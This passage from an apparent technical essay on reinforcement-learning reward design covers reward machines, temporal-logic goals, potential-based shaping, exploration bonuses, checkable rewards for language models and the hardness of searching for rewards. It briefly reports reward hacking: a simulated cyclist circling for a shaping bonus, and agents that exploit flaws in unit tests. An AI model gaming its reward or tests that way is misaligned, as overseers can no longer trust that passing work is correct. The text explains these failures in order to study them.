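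Alice's two-room task breaks the fifth condition. If Bob took action 1 in Left, she prefers action 2 in Right, and if he took action 2 in Left, she prefers action 1 in Right. Since γ(t) can't be negative, an earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but can't reverse it.

Goals with a hard limit violate independence. Suppose a courier company wants to make as many deliveries as possible while breaking no more than one parcel a day on average. Plan A averages 10 deliveries and 1 broken parcel a day. Plan B averages 20 deliveries and 2 broken parcels, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. If a coin flip instead decides each day between following the plan and taking the day off, A averages 5 deliveries and half a broken parcel, and B averages 10 deliveries and 1 broken parcel. Both are now within the limit, so the company prefers B.

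Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion for designers with several objectives, each with its own reward. A single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express maximising one objective while keeping another at or above a minimum, giving one objective absolute priority, or making the worst-served objective as good as possible.

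A small example shows why no single reward can express the goal of maximizing the worst-served objective. An agent in a single state chooses at each step between an action that earns 1 for speed and an action that earns 1 for safety. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the same action gives a total of 10 for one objective and 0 for the other, while tossing a fair coin at each step gives an average total of 5 for each. The designer prefers the coin because its lower total is 5 instead of 0. But under any single reward, the value of tossing the coin is the average of the values of the two fixed policies, so it can't be higher than both.

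These results count against the reward hypothesis only if a sensible goal can break the conditions. Few people would defend circular preferences. Completeness is more contentious, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that researchers should be open to other ways of describing goals. The courier company's limit is an ordinary business requirement, so it is hard to dismiss every violation of independence as a mistake.

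Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky have shown that people's choices regularly break the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it. This distinction is less useful for a system that has to infer the goal from behaviour than for a designer who can state it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that an inferred reward may be inadequate if the preferences behind it don't fit the axioms.

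### Giving the reward a memory

If the reward took Bob's previous move into account, Alice could convey "always move in the same direction" by subtracting 1 whenever he changed direction. In the task with two rooms, she could reward him in Right for doing the opposite of what he had just done in Left.

A reward machine is a standard form of this idea. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule that updates the internal state after each step, and a rule that sets the reward from the internal state and the latest step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, and scores policies by the average reward per step over an endless run.

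No Markov reward works here. A successful car visits the station once and then loops at its starting point forever, so that loop determines its long-run average reward. A car that never visits the station loops in the same place and gets the same average. A reward machine with three internal states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one.

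Memory also lets a reward express caution about risk. A designer may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can replace the return with a curved function of it, such as its logarithm, for every conceivable trajectory. But in a task of fixed length without discounting, a reward that depends on the running total can equal the change in that total's square root at each step. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24, and the gamble about 1.66 on average.

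A reward machine doesn't need a new kind of learning algorithm. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard construction, which makes the reward Markov again by combining the environment's state with the machine's internal state. The results of Abel and colleagues therefore apply to a task with a fixed set of states, and a designer who can add information to the states can avoid many of the limits they found.

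The extra states make learning harder. An agent with two actions has over a million action sequences in twenty steps, and if each counts as a separate state, the agent will rarely see the same state twice. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason to focus on Markov rewards. A good reward machine stores only what the task requires. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) base rewards partly on the current and previous subtask, which lets a designer specify the order of subtasks and how the agent should carry out each one. They prove that such rewards can express strictly more than rewards based on state and action alone.

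Some goals can't be expressed even by a reward based on the full history. Such a reward ranks gambles by their expected total, so the four conditions from von Neumann and Morgenstern still apply. It therefore can't express the courier company's full ranking of plans.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language. Like a string of letters, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. For them, the meaning of a reward function is the preferences over behaviour that it produces, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. The theorems then concern which meanings the language can express. Abel and Ho stress that expressiveness is only one way to judge a language for goals. Markov rewards have lasted partly because they suit efficient planning and learning methods, including those built on the Bellman equation.

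### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to check whether systems behave correctly, is another language for goals. Its formulas combine statements about the present with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) translate some standard control tasks into LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart becomes "always upright", driving a car up a hill becomes "eventually at the goal", and swinging up a pendulum becomes "eventually always upright". A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

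Most learning algorithms need rewards, so researchers have looked for ways to translate formulas into rewards. A useful translation can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them in advance. It must also preserve optimality, meaning that any policy best for the reward is also best for the formula, whatever the probabilities are.

Discounting makes this impossible even for "eventually reach the goal". Suppose the agent can keep trying a door that opens with probability p at each attempt, or make a single jump that succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck. The door is the better choice, because it is certain to open eventually. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the jump is worth 0.9 and the door is worth

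$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

| Chance that the door opens | Discount factor | Value of the door | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | Jump |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | Door |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Jump |

Raising γ fixes the problem for one door, but the problem returns with a door that opens less often, so the designer would have to know p to choose γ. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even one based on the entire history. Le and colleagues explain that earlier translations into discounted rewards also generally preserved optimality only with a suitable discount factor, and choosing one required knowing the unknown probabilities.

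Averaging reward over an endless run removes the penalty for delay. For "eventually reach the goal", a reward machine can give 1 per step from the moment the agent arrives, and the expected average then equals the probability of arriving. Goals that require something to happen infinitely often are harder. Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to a checkpoint forever, however rarely. A machine that only registers checkpoint visits has to give more reward for frequent visits than for none. Very rare visits fully satisfy the goal but receive hardly more reward than none, so the robot may risk failing in order to visit more often. Alur and colleagues proved that every machine of this type fails in some environment, and they left open whether a machine that also uses the environment's states and actions could succeed.

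Le and colleagues proved that it can, for every LTL formula and for the larger class of ω-regular goals, which a device with finite memory can check on an endless run. Their reward machine tracks progress towards the goal and records every transition the agent has experienced. It uses this record to find the groups of states in which the agent could stay for ever while satisfying the goal, and fixes one action per state for each group. The agent earns 1 per step while it follows those actions and 0 after it departs from them, until it discovers a transition that changes which groups qualify. Time spent on discovery does not lower the average reward, because a finite stretch has no effect on an average over an endless run. A policy that comes close to the best average reward comes equally close to the best probability of satisfying the formula.

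This approach needs a reward machine whose size can grow exponentially with the problem, since it has to record which transitions have occurred. The guarantee for learning also holds only in the limit, so the designer can't know in advance how long training must last. Yang and colleagues show that this second limitation comes from the goals themselves. If the only informative transition has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, an agent that trains for 1,000 steps has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it, and otherwise has to guess which action is right. They prove that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability after a known number of steps, only for formulas whose truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps. A designer can get that guarantee by replacing "eventually reach the goal" with "reach the goal within 1,000 steps", but an agent trained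 on the new formula may choose a risky shortcut over a slower route that is certain to reach the goal.

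## Cases where the right reward can be written as a formula

Many complex tasks have a reward with a short closed form. Sorg scored an Othello program 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Othello has an estimated 10⁵⁸ possible lines of play, but an agent that could search all of them would need no other reward, because an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective.

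This case assumes that the designer can state the objective, that a reward can express it, and that the agent has no limits that matter. Nobody can state the whole objective for driving, and no reward expresses the courier company's ranking of plans. Most real agents also have limits, so we also need to know whether a formula can help a limited agent.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

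A designer can keep the objective as the reward and add a second term as a hint. The agent may then pursue the hint instead of the objective, like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this failure with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that doesn't discount can earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then earns −2.

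Ng, Harada and Russell turned this fix into a general method in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, the discounted hints add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

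The sum telescopes, meaning its middle terms cancel, so the total over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The hints therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In tasks that end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes. If one ending has a higher potential than another, the agent has a reason to prefer it that is unrelated to the objective. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at every ending, which Bahrpeyma gives as a standard sufficient condition.

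The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the main result back to Porteus in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell added a partial converse, showing that no other hint based on single transitions is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not rule out other hints, since a designer who knows something about the environment may be able to show that a different hint is safe there.

The theorem holds for any potential, so a designer can guess one. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent crosses a square grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner and receives a reward of -1 for each step. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The agent should gain roughly 0.8 squares per step, so the researchers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This is a closed form in the looser sense, since anyone with the map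 can write it down. It sped up learning, and so did a potential half as large.

### The perfect potential requires the solution

The distance formula approximates V\*, the value function of the best policy. A corridor with three squares, Start, Middle and Goal, shows what happens when the potential equals V\* exactly. The agent can go forward or back. Reaching Goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Going back from Start gives 0.5 and leaves the agent at Start, and all other moves give nothing. With γ = 0.9, V\* is 10 at Middle and 9 at Start. Going back from Start for ever would be worth only 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

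| Square | Action | Original reward | Reward with Φ = V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Back | 0.5 | 0.5 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.4 |
| Start | Forward | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Middle | Back | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 10 = −1.9 |
| Middle | Forward | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

An agent that looks one step ahead and uses the original reward stays at Start, collecting 0.5 each time. With the shaped reward, the same agent goes straight to Goal. This works in any MDP where the agent can compute the expected reward of each action, because the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in every state and negative for every worse action.

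But the designer had to know V\* to write the potential. In the corridor, that meant comparing 9 with 5, which already determines what the agent should do at Start. In a large task, computing V\* is as hard as solving the task, so a designer who had done it would not need to train an agent. A potential can save work only if it is an approximation of V\* that is easy to compute, like the distance on the grid.

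Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. A Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts its table at Q(s, a) = Φ(s). The two also act identically if they choose actions by comparing entries within a state. For such an agent, a potential-based queen bonus in chess therefore has the same effect as the better initial value estimates that Sutton and Barto recommend.

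The speedup depends on the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 test on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, found that potential-based hints sped up learning only marginally. They were more robust to changes in their scale than ordinary hints, which makes them easier to tune. According to the paper, most successful robot learning has relied on ordinary hints, which come with no guarantee about the best policy.

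### Planners that need more than a potential

Preserving the best policy is a poor goal when the agent can't find that policy. Sorg compared potential-based rewards with unrestricted ones for agents that plan by simulating a fixed number of steps. For these agents, adding a potential-based reward at each step amounts to adding a bonus for the state where the simulation stops. If the agent considers every possible outcome with its correct probability, V\* is a perfect bonus because it supplies the value of everything beyond that state.

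Planners for large tasks can't consider every outcome, so they sample a few. Suppose a move slips sideways one time in five and the planner samples each move twice. In 32 per cent of cases exactly one sample is a slip, and the planner treats a one-in-five risk as an even chance. Planners also overestimate value when they choose the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0.5 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the higher estimate averages 0.55. Both errors arise at every simulated step, and they compound as the planner looks further ahead.

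A potential can't correct an error in the middle of a simulated path, because two paths with the same length, start and end receive the same total adjustment, whatever happens in between. An unrestricted reward can favour one of them.

Sorg tested this in small mazes with pits that send the agent back to the start. The planner sampled each move twice, and the agent slipped with the same probability as above. With the best unrestricted rewards, the agent behaved almost optimally at every planning depth and did better than with the best potential-based rewards. With V\* as the potential, the agent did worse planning three steps ahead than one, because the extra steps added more error than the exact values could remove.

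In Othello, Sorg's program estimated the value of moves from 100 simulated continuations, and both kinds of reward used the same features of the board. When the program looked two moves ahead, the unrestricted reward had no advantage over the potential-based one. At sixteen moves, the program clearly won more with the unrestricted reward. At thirty-two, there was no reliable difference between the best rewards of each kind, perhaps because 100 simulations were too few for such long continuations. Potential-based shaping is therefore a safe formula, but whether it is the best one depends on how the agent plans.

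### Rewards for exploring

A good potential requires knowledge of the environment. An exploration bonus can do without it, because it can depend only on what the agent has already tried. The simplest setting is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. An agent that always picks the machine with the best record may abandon a good one after a single unlucky pull. A standard method adds a bonus to each machine's average payout:

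$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here N is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of that machine, and c is a constant. After 100 pulls with c = 1, the bonus is 1.07 for a machine pulled four times and 0.27 for one pulled 64 times. With a suitable c, the expected loss compared with always choosing the best machine grows only as the logarithm of N.

In an MDP, the agent also has to reach the states worth exploring. Strehl and Littman proposed a bonus of β/√n for taking an action that the agent has tried n times in that state, and Kolter and Ng proposed β/(n + 1). Neither formula accounts for what the agent may know about similarities between states. If a robot's wheels slip equally often in every room, testing them in one room is enough, but these bonuses would still reward the robot for testing them in every other room.

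Sorg's bonus takes such knowledge into account. The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates these beliefs as it observes more. An ideal planner would consider how each future observation might change its beliefs, but there are usually far too many possible beliefs for that. Sorg's agent instead averages over its current beliefs to get a single MDP and plans as if that MDP were correct. Such a plan gives no value to finding things out, so Sorg adds

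$$\text{bonus}(s,a) = \beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a) + \beta_T\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s'}\sigma_T^2(s'\mid s,a)}$$

In this formula, σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the reward for action a in state s, and σ_T is the standard deviation of its beliefs about the probability of moving to s′. Both measure the agent's ignorance, so an agent certain that a coin is fair gets no bonus for tossing it, although the result is random.

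The argument for the bonus uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie many standard deviations from its mean. If the weights β are large enough, the agent very probably overestimates the value of the best policy from every state, so it favors actions that might be good. Either they turn out well or the agent learns that they don't, and their bonus shrinks. Sorg proves that, with high probability, such an agent acts close to optimally in the true environment on all but a bounded number of steps.

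The bound depends on what the agent knows at the start. If it knows that every action has a fixed outcome, one try of each action in each state is enough. If it starts with independent beliefs about every action in every state, the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n, much like Strehl and Littman's.

The theorem even supplies the weights. The one for transitions is

$$\beta_T = \frac{\gamma S}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\rho}}$$

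where S is the number of states and ρ is a small probability of error. For an environment with five states and two actions, γ = 0.95 and a 90 per cent chance that the guarantee holds, β_T comes to about 8,500, when no ordinary reward exceeds 1. For an action with two outcomes, at 80 and 20 per cent, independent beliefs would keep the bonus above 0.1 for more than two billion tries. The formula is a closed form, but it covers the worst case, and nobody would expect it to give the best reward.

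In the experiments Sorg therefore found the weights by search. One of them used a chain of five states. Moving along the chain earns nothing until the end, where each further attempt earns 1, while going back to the start always earns 0.2. One time in five, the agent's action has the effect of the other one. These were the average totals over 1,000 steps, compared with about 3,677 for an agent that knows the best policy from the start:

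| Bonus | Independent beliefs about every state and action | Agent knows that slips don't depend on the state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,078 | 3,257 |
| β/(n + 1) | 3,430 | 3,642 |
| β/√n | 3,462 | 3,642 |
| Sorg's variance bonus | 3,465 | 3,637 |

Having a bonus made a clear difference, but the gaps between the three formulas are within the margin of error. Sorg did find that the variance bonus had an advantage in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which careless exploration is fatal and prior knowledge matters more.

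All these guarantees for MDPs assume that the agent can compute the best policy for its modified reward. This is easy with five states but infeasible in Othello. The bonus makes up for the agent's inability to plan for what it will learn, but the agent must still plan very well in other respects.

An exploration bonus can also change which policy is best, because it generally isn't potential-based. A bonus based on visit counts fades as the agent gains experience, which limits this effect. Bahrpeyma also describes newer methods that convert exploration bonuses into a potential-based form.

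### Rewards from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often tell whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the program's verdict to train a language model:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the check accepts answer } y \text{ to problem } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The check may be a proof checker, which tests whether each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic. For code, it may be a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For a problem with a single numerical answer, it may compare the submitted answer with the correct one. The rule is a closed form in the looser sense, although people may have to write the problems, the tests or the answer key.

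This works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A designer can therefore write an exact reward for problems they can't solve.

The reward still arrives only at the end, as it does in chess. A common training method has the model try the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the successes. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

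A correct reward is of little use to a model that almost never receives it, so the model's existing ability matters. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 97 per cent of the time. With a chance of one in a thousand, the figure is less than 2 per cent. Designers therefore choose problems within the model's reach and start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

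The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential early demonstration in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers, code that passed tests and responses in a set format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes rapid progress by AI systems on tasks where success is easy to verify.

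### What a correctness check leaves out

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. Its reward didn't measure clarity, so a muddled derivation with the right final number scored as high as a clear one. DeepSeek gave the successor model, R1, an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The formula was again short, but it measured only one part of clarity, since a text entirely in English can still be incomprehensible.

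Other qualities are harder to reduce to a count. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but not whether the theorem is interesting, or whether its formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A program can pass its unit tests and still delete a user's files in a situation nobody tested, and an agent may learn to exploit flaws in the tests. Safety depends on what a system does across many situations, so a check on one answer can't establish it. For qualities like these, designers often use a written rubric or another model as the judge, and the reward then depends on someone's judgement of what counts as good.

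Gains on checkable tasks may or may not carry over to other work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project tests AI agents on long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

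This is direct evidence that success on checkable problems had not yet produced competent independent research, but it doesn't show that the reward was responsible. An agent might also fail because research projects are longer than most exercises with an answer key and require it to choose its own question. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train the same model with and without checkable rewards and compare the two on open-ended work.

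## Why searching for the best reward becomes intractable

When a task has a correctness check, the designer can use that check as the reward and doesn't need to search for one. For most other tasks, designers find a reward by trying several. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent considered their rewards suboptimal.

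To find out how good each candidate reward is, the designer has to train an agent on it and measure what the agent does. The search for R\*, the reward under which the agent scores highest on the designer's measure, is therefore a bilevel problem, meaning that it has one optimisation inside another. In the inner loop, an agent learns to maximise a given reward, while the outer loop varies the reward to raise the agent's score.

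Even a small problem can take a lot of computation. In Fish-or-Bait, a world of 36 squares, Sorg tried 39 values for each of three numbers, which makes 59,319 rewards. Testing each one for a single life of 50,000 steps takes about 3 billion steps. One life is rarely enough, because luck affects the score. If scores vary between lives with a standard deviation of 500, and two rewards differ by 50 on average, the designer needs about 800 lives with each reward before the difference is twice its standard error. For a difference of 25, it takes about 3,200.

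### How fast the candidates multiply

Suppose the reward depends on m yes/no features, such as hungry or not and thirsty or not. The features can combine in 2ᵐ ways, and a reward table needs an entry for each combination. If each entry can take k values, the number of tables is

$$k^{(2^m)}$$

With ten possible values, and a computer that could train and score a million agents per second, the search would take this long:

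| Yes/no features | Entries in the table | Possible rewards | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 10¹⁶ | About 300 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10³² | About 3 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10¹⁰²⁴ | About 10¹⁰¹¹ years |

Many of these tables produce the same behaviour, but this barely shrinks the search. Even if a billion tables produced each behaviour, ten features would still leave 10¹⁰¹⁵ behaviours to compare.

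A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. An MDP with 100 states and four actions has about 10⁶⁰ policies, yet standard methods find the best one quickly, because the Bellman equation lets them calculate each state's value from the values of neighbouring states. A search for rewards would be as hopeless as the table suggests only if knowing one reward's score didn't help predict any other's. The difficulty therefore depends on how much structure the designer can find or impose.

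### What a simpler form saves and loses

The easiest structure to impose is a sum, where the designer gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. Ten features with ten possible weights each make 10¹⁰ possible rewards, which the same computer could try in under three hours.

This simplification leaves out interactions between features. In the best reward for the hungry and thirsty agent, being thirsty lowered the reward by 0.04 when the agent was hungry and raised it by 0.5 when it was not. A sum has to change the reward by the same amount in both cases, so it can't reproduce that table. It might still do nearly as well, since the agent's fitness may depend much more on one of these numbers than on the other, but the designer can't know this without testing the richer form too.

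Sorg compared a rich form of reward function with a simple one in a foraging grid where the agent could always see the worm. The rich form was a table with 324 entries, one for each combination of observation and action. The simple form had four weights: for the designer's own reward, for a constant, for the time since the agent last visited a place, and for the time since it last took a given action there. A gradient method, explained below, tuned both forms while the agent foraged.

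With the table, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible intake. With four weights, agents that planned four to six steps ahead got close to it sooner than with the table, but agents that planned fewer than four steps ahead never reached it because they needed more guidance. The four-weight reward could send an agent to places it had neglected, but it couldn't direct a short-sighted agent down the right corridor towards a distant worm.

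### Computing a reward without training anyone

In some cases the designer can skip the inner loop. Abel and colleagues assume an agent that finds the best policy for any reward, and a designer who knows the environment's transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s. The value of the policy is

$$v = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

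The numbers ρ(s, a) don't depend on the reward. Once the designer has computed them, the requirement that one policy be worth more than another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming solves systems of such inequalities in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

If Alice supplies a set of acceptable policies, the program compares them only with their unacceptable neighbours, which are unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions, a policy has eight neighbours. These comparisons are enough because any series of one-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one must enter the acceptable set through such a neighbour. The program then maximizes the gap between acceptable policies and these neighbours. If the largest possible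 gap is zero, no suitable reward exists.

The guarantee is limited because "polynomial" refers to the number of states and the length of Alice's list. The number of states doubles with every added yes/no variable, and the list can grow even faster. For example, with ten states and four actions, a complete ranking of the policies has 1,048,576 entries.

Alice also has to know which policies she wants. Abel and colleagues tested one of the computed rewards on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping at each move. A Q-learning agent found an acceptable policy much faster with this reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They expected this because Alice's description already contained so much knowledge about how to act. The linear program turns policies she already knows are acceptable into rewards, whereas the search for R\* is supposed to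 help when nobody knows which policies are good.

Even this translation becomes hard if the rewards must come from a small set of values. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when each reward must be either 0 or 1. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

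The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. The puzzle, a version of 3-SAT, is to make each variable true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions such as "at least one of x, y and z is true". In the corresponding environment, the agent acts once, and each action leads at random to one of several end states.

1. Every variable x has two end states, "x true" and "x false", and an action that reaches each of them half the time. Alice requires this action to be worth more than 0 and less than 1, so exactly one of the two states must carry a reward of 1.
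2. For the condition above, another action leads to "x true", "y true" and "z true" with equal probability. Alice requires it to be worth more than 0, so at least one of those states must carry a reward of 1. Conditions about false variables work in a similar way.

Any rewards that meet Alice's requirements therefore solve the puzzle. If fractions are allowed, the requirements are easy to meet, because a reward of 0.5 for each of these end states satisfies them all. But these rewards don't determine which variables are true, and rounding them all up to 1 breaks the first requirement.

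### Spending a limited budget on bonuses

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, find a different source of difficulty. In their setting, the agent already has its own reward, and the designer, called the principal, can only add bonuses to it. One example is a navigation app that tries to get drivers to use quieter roads. The bonuses, summed over all state-action pairs, cannot exceed a budget B. The agent then chooses the policy that is best for itself and settles ties in the principal's favour.

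Suppose a driver gets one of three trips at random. On each trip the usual road is worth 0 to both parties, while a detour costs the driver something and benefits the app:

| Trip | Driver's loss from the detour | App's gain from the detour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With a budget of 1, the app can't pay for all three detours. Trip A has the highest gain per unit of bonus, but paying for it leaves 0.4, which isn't enough for either of the others. The app then gains 0.9 on one trip in three, an average of 0.3. Paying for B and C instead uses the whole budget and gives an average gain of 1.3/3, or about 0.43. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Three items have eight possible subsets, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Since any knapsack problem can take this form, designing bonuses on a budget is NP-hard.

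The budget is what makes it hard. With 1.6 to spend, the app would simply pay for every detour. For the classes of problem they study, Ben-Porat and colleagues give the cheapest bonuses that induce the principal's favourite policy as a formula. Wherever that policy takes action a in state s, the bonus is

$$Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$$

where a\* is the action the agent would otherwise choose and Q is the agent's own estimate of the return, assuming it acts in its own interest afterwards. The bonus exactly covers the agent's loss.

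The cheapest bonuses leave the agent no better off than before, so the bonus needed to change its action in one state doesn't depend on bonuses it may collect later. This makes good approximations possible in a tree, where only one earlier state leads to each state. An algorithm called STAR starts at the ends of the branches and works backwards, recording the best result achievable from each state with each amount of money. It matches the best result possible with budget B while spending at most B(1 + α), for any small α the designer chooses. Halving α multiplies the bound on its running time by eight.

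Road networks aren't trees, because several routes can lead to the same junction. A second algorithm, DFAR, handles such networks if each action always has the same outcome in a given state and the task has a fixed length H. For each state, it keeps the pairs of reward totals, one for the agent and one for the principal, that no other pair beats on both counts. The principal can get the agent to take any route that lowers the agent's total by at most the budget B. If all rewards are multiples of some small number ε, DFAR finds the exact optimum. Otherwise it may exceed the budget by Hε and fall Hε short of the optimum, which is 0.05 for five steps and ε = 0.01. Ben-Porat and colleagues compared DFAR with an exhaustive search on 10,000 random problems, each small enough to have only 100,000 routes, and its results stayed within the guarantee.

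Other reward design problems don't allow such approximations. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) consider a designer who wants to keep an agent away from forbidden actions while changing its existing reward as little as possible. They prove that even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a change within a certain factor of the smallest, and that factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The problem is hard because there are many ways to behave acceptably, and each may need a different change to the reward.

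The difficulty also disappears when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose there is one state, where an allowed action has a reward of 2 and two forbidden actions have rewards of 5 and 3. If the allowed action's reward must be at least 1 higher than the others, the smallest change is to raise the 2 to 4 and lower the 5 to 3. Banihashem and colleagues give a general rule like this, where the designer raises the reward of the best allowed action and lowers any other reward above a common ceiling to that ceiling.

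### What NP-hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst cases in a class of problems, so typical cases may still be easy. People routinely solve large knapsack problems, for example. A particular task may also have a formula. If all three detours cost the driver 0.5, the app can simply pay for the ones with the highest gains, without searching.

The proofs also depend on restrictions that a designer may not face, such as a budget, a choice between only two values or a penalty for changing an existing reward. None models an agent that learns imperfectly, which is the case where R\* is useful. They show that reward design can be hard even when the agent's response is perfectly predictable. With a learning agent, the designer usually has to run it to find out how it responds.

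If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Even if it's true, reward design might not take exponential time, because a running time can grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. For example, 2 to the power √n grows this way, and it is already about 10³⁰ when n is 10,000.

### Following a gradient

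Practical methods try to improve a reasonable reward, with no guarantee of finding the best one. The most common approach estimates how the designer's score would change if each number in the reward changed slightly, then moves all the numbers in the direction that raises the score.

Sorg's method does this within a single life of the agent. It relies on the observation that a planning agent turns its reward into behaviour by a known calculation, so the numbers in the reward are indirectly settings of the policy. The agent plans a few steps ahead and chooses actions at random, strongly favouring those with higher planned values. While planning, it also calculates how each reward parameter β affects the probability μ(a) of the action it takes. After each step it makes two updates:

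$$z \leftarrow \xi z + \nabla_\beta \log \mu(a), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\, r\, z$$

Here r is the designer's reward, α is a learning rate, and ξ is a number below 1 that makes older actions count for less. The vector z is a fading record of which changes to the reward would have made recent actions more likely. When the agent eats a worm, r is positive, and the update changes β to make the actions leading up to the meal more likely.

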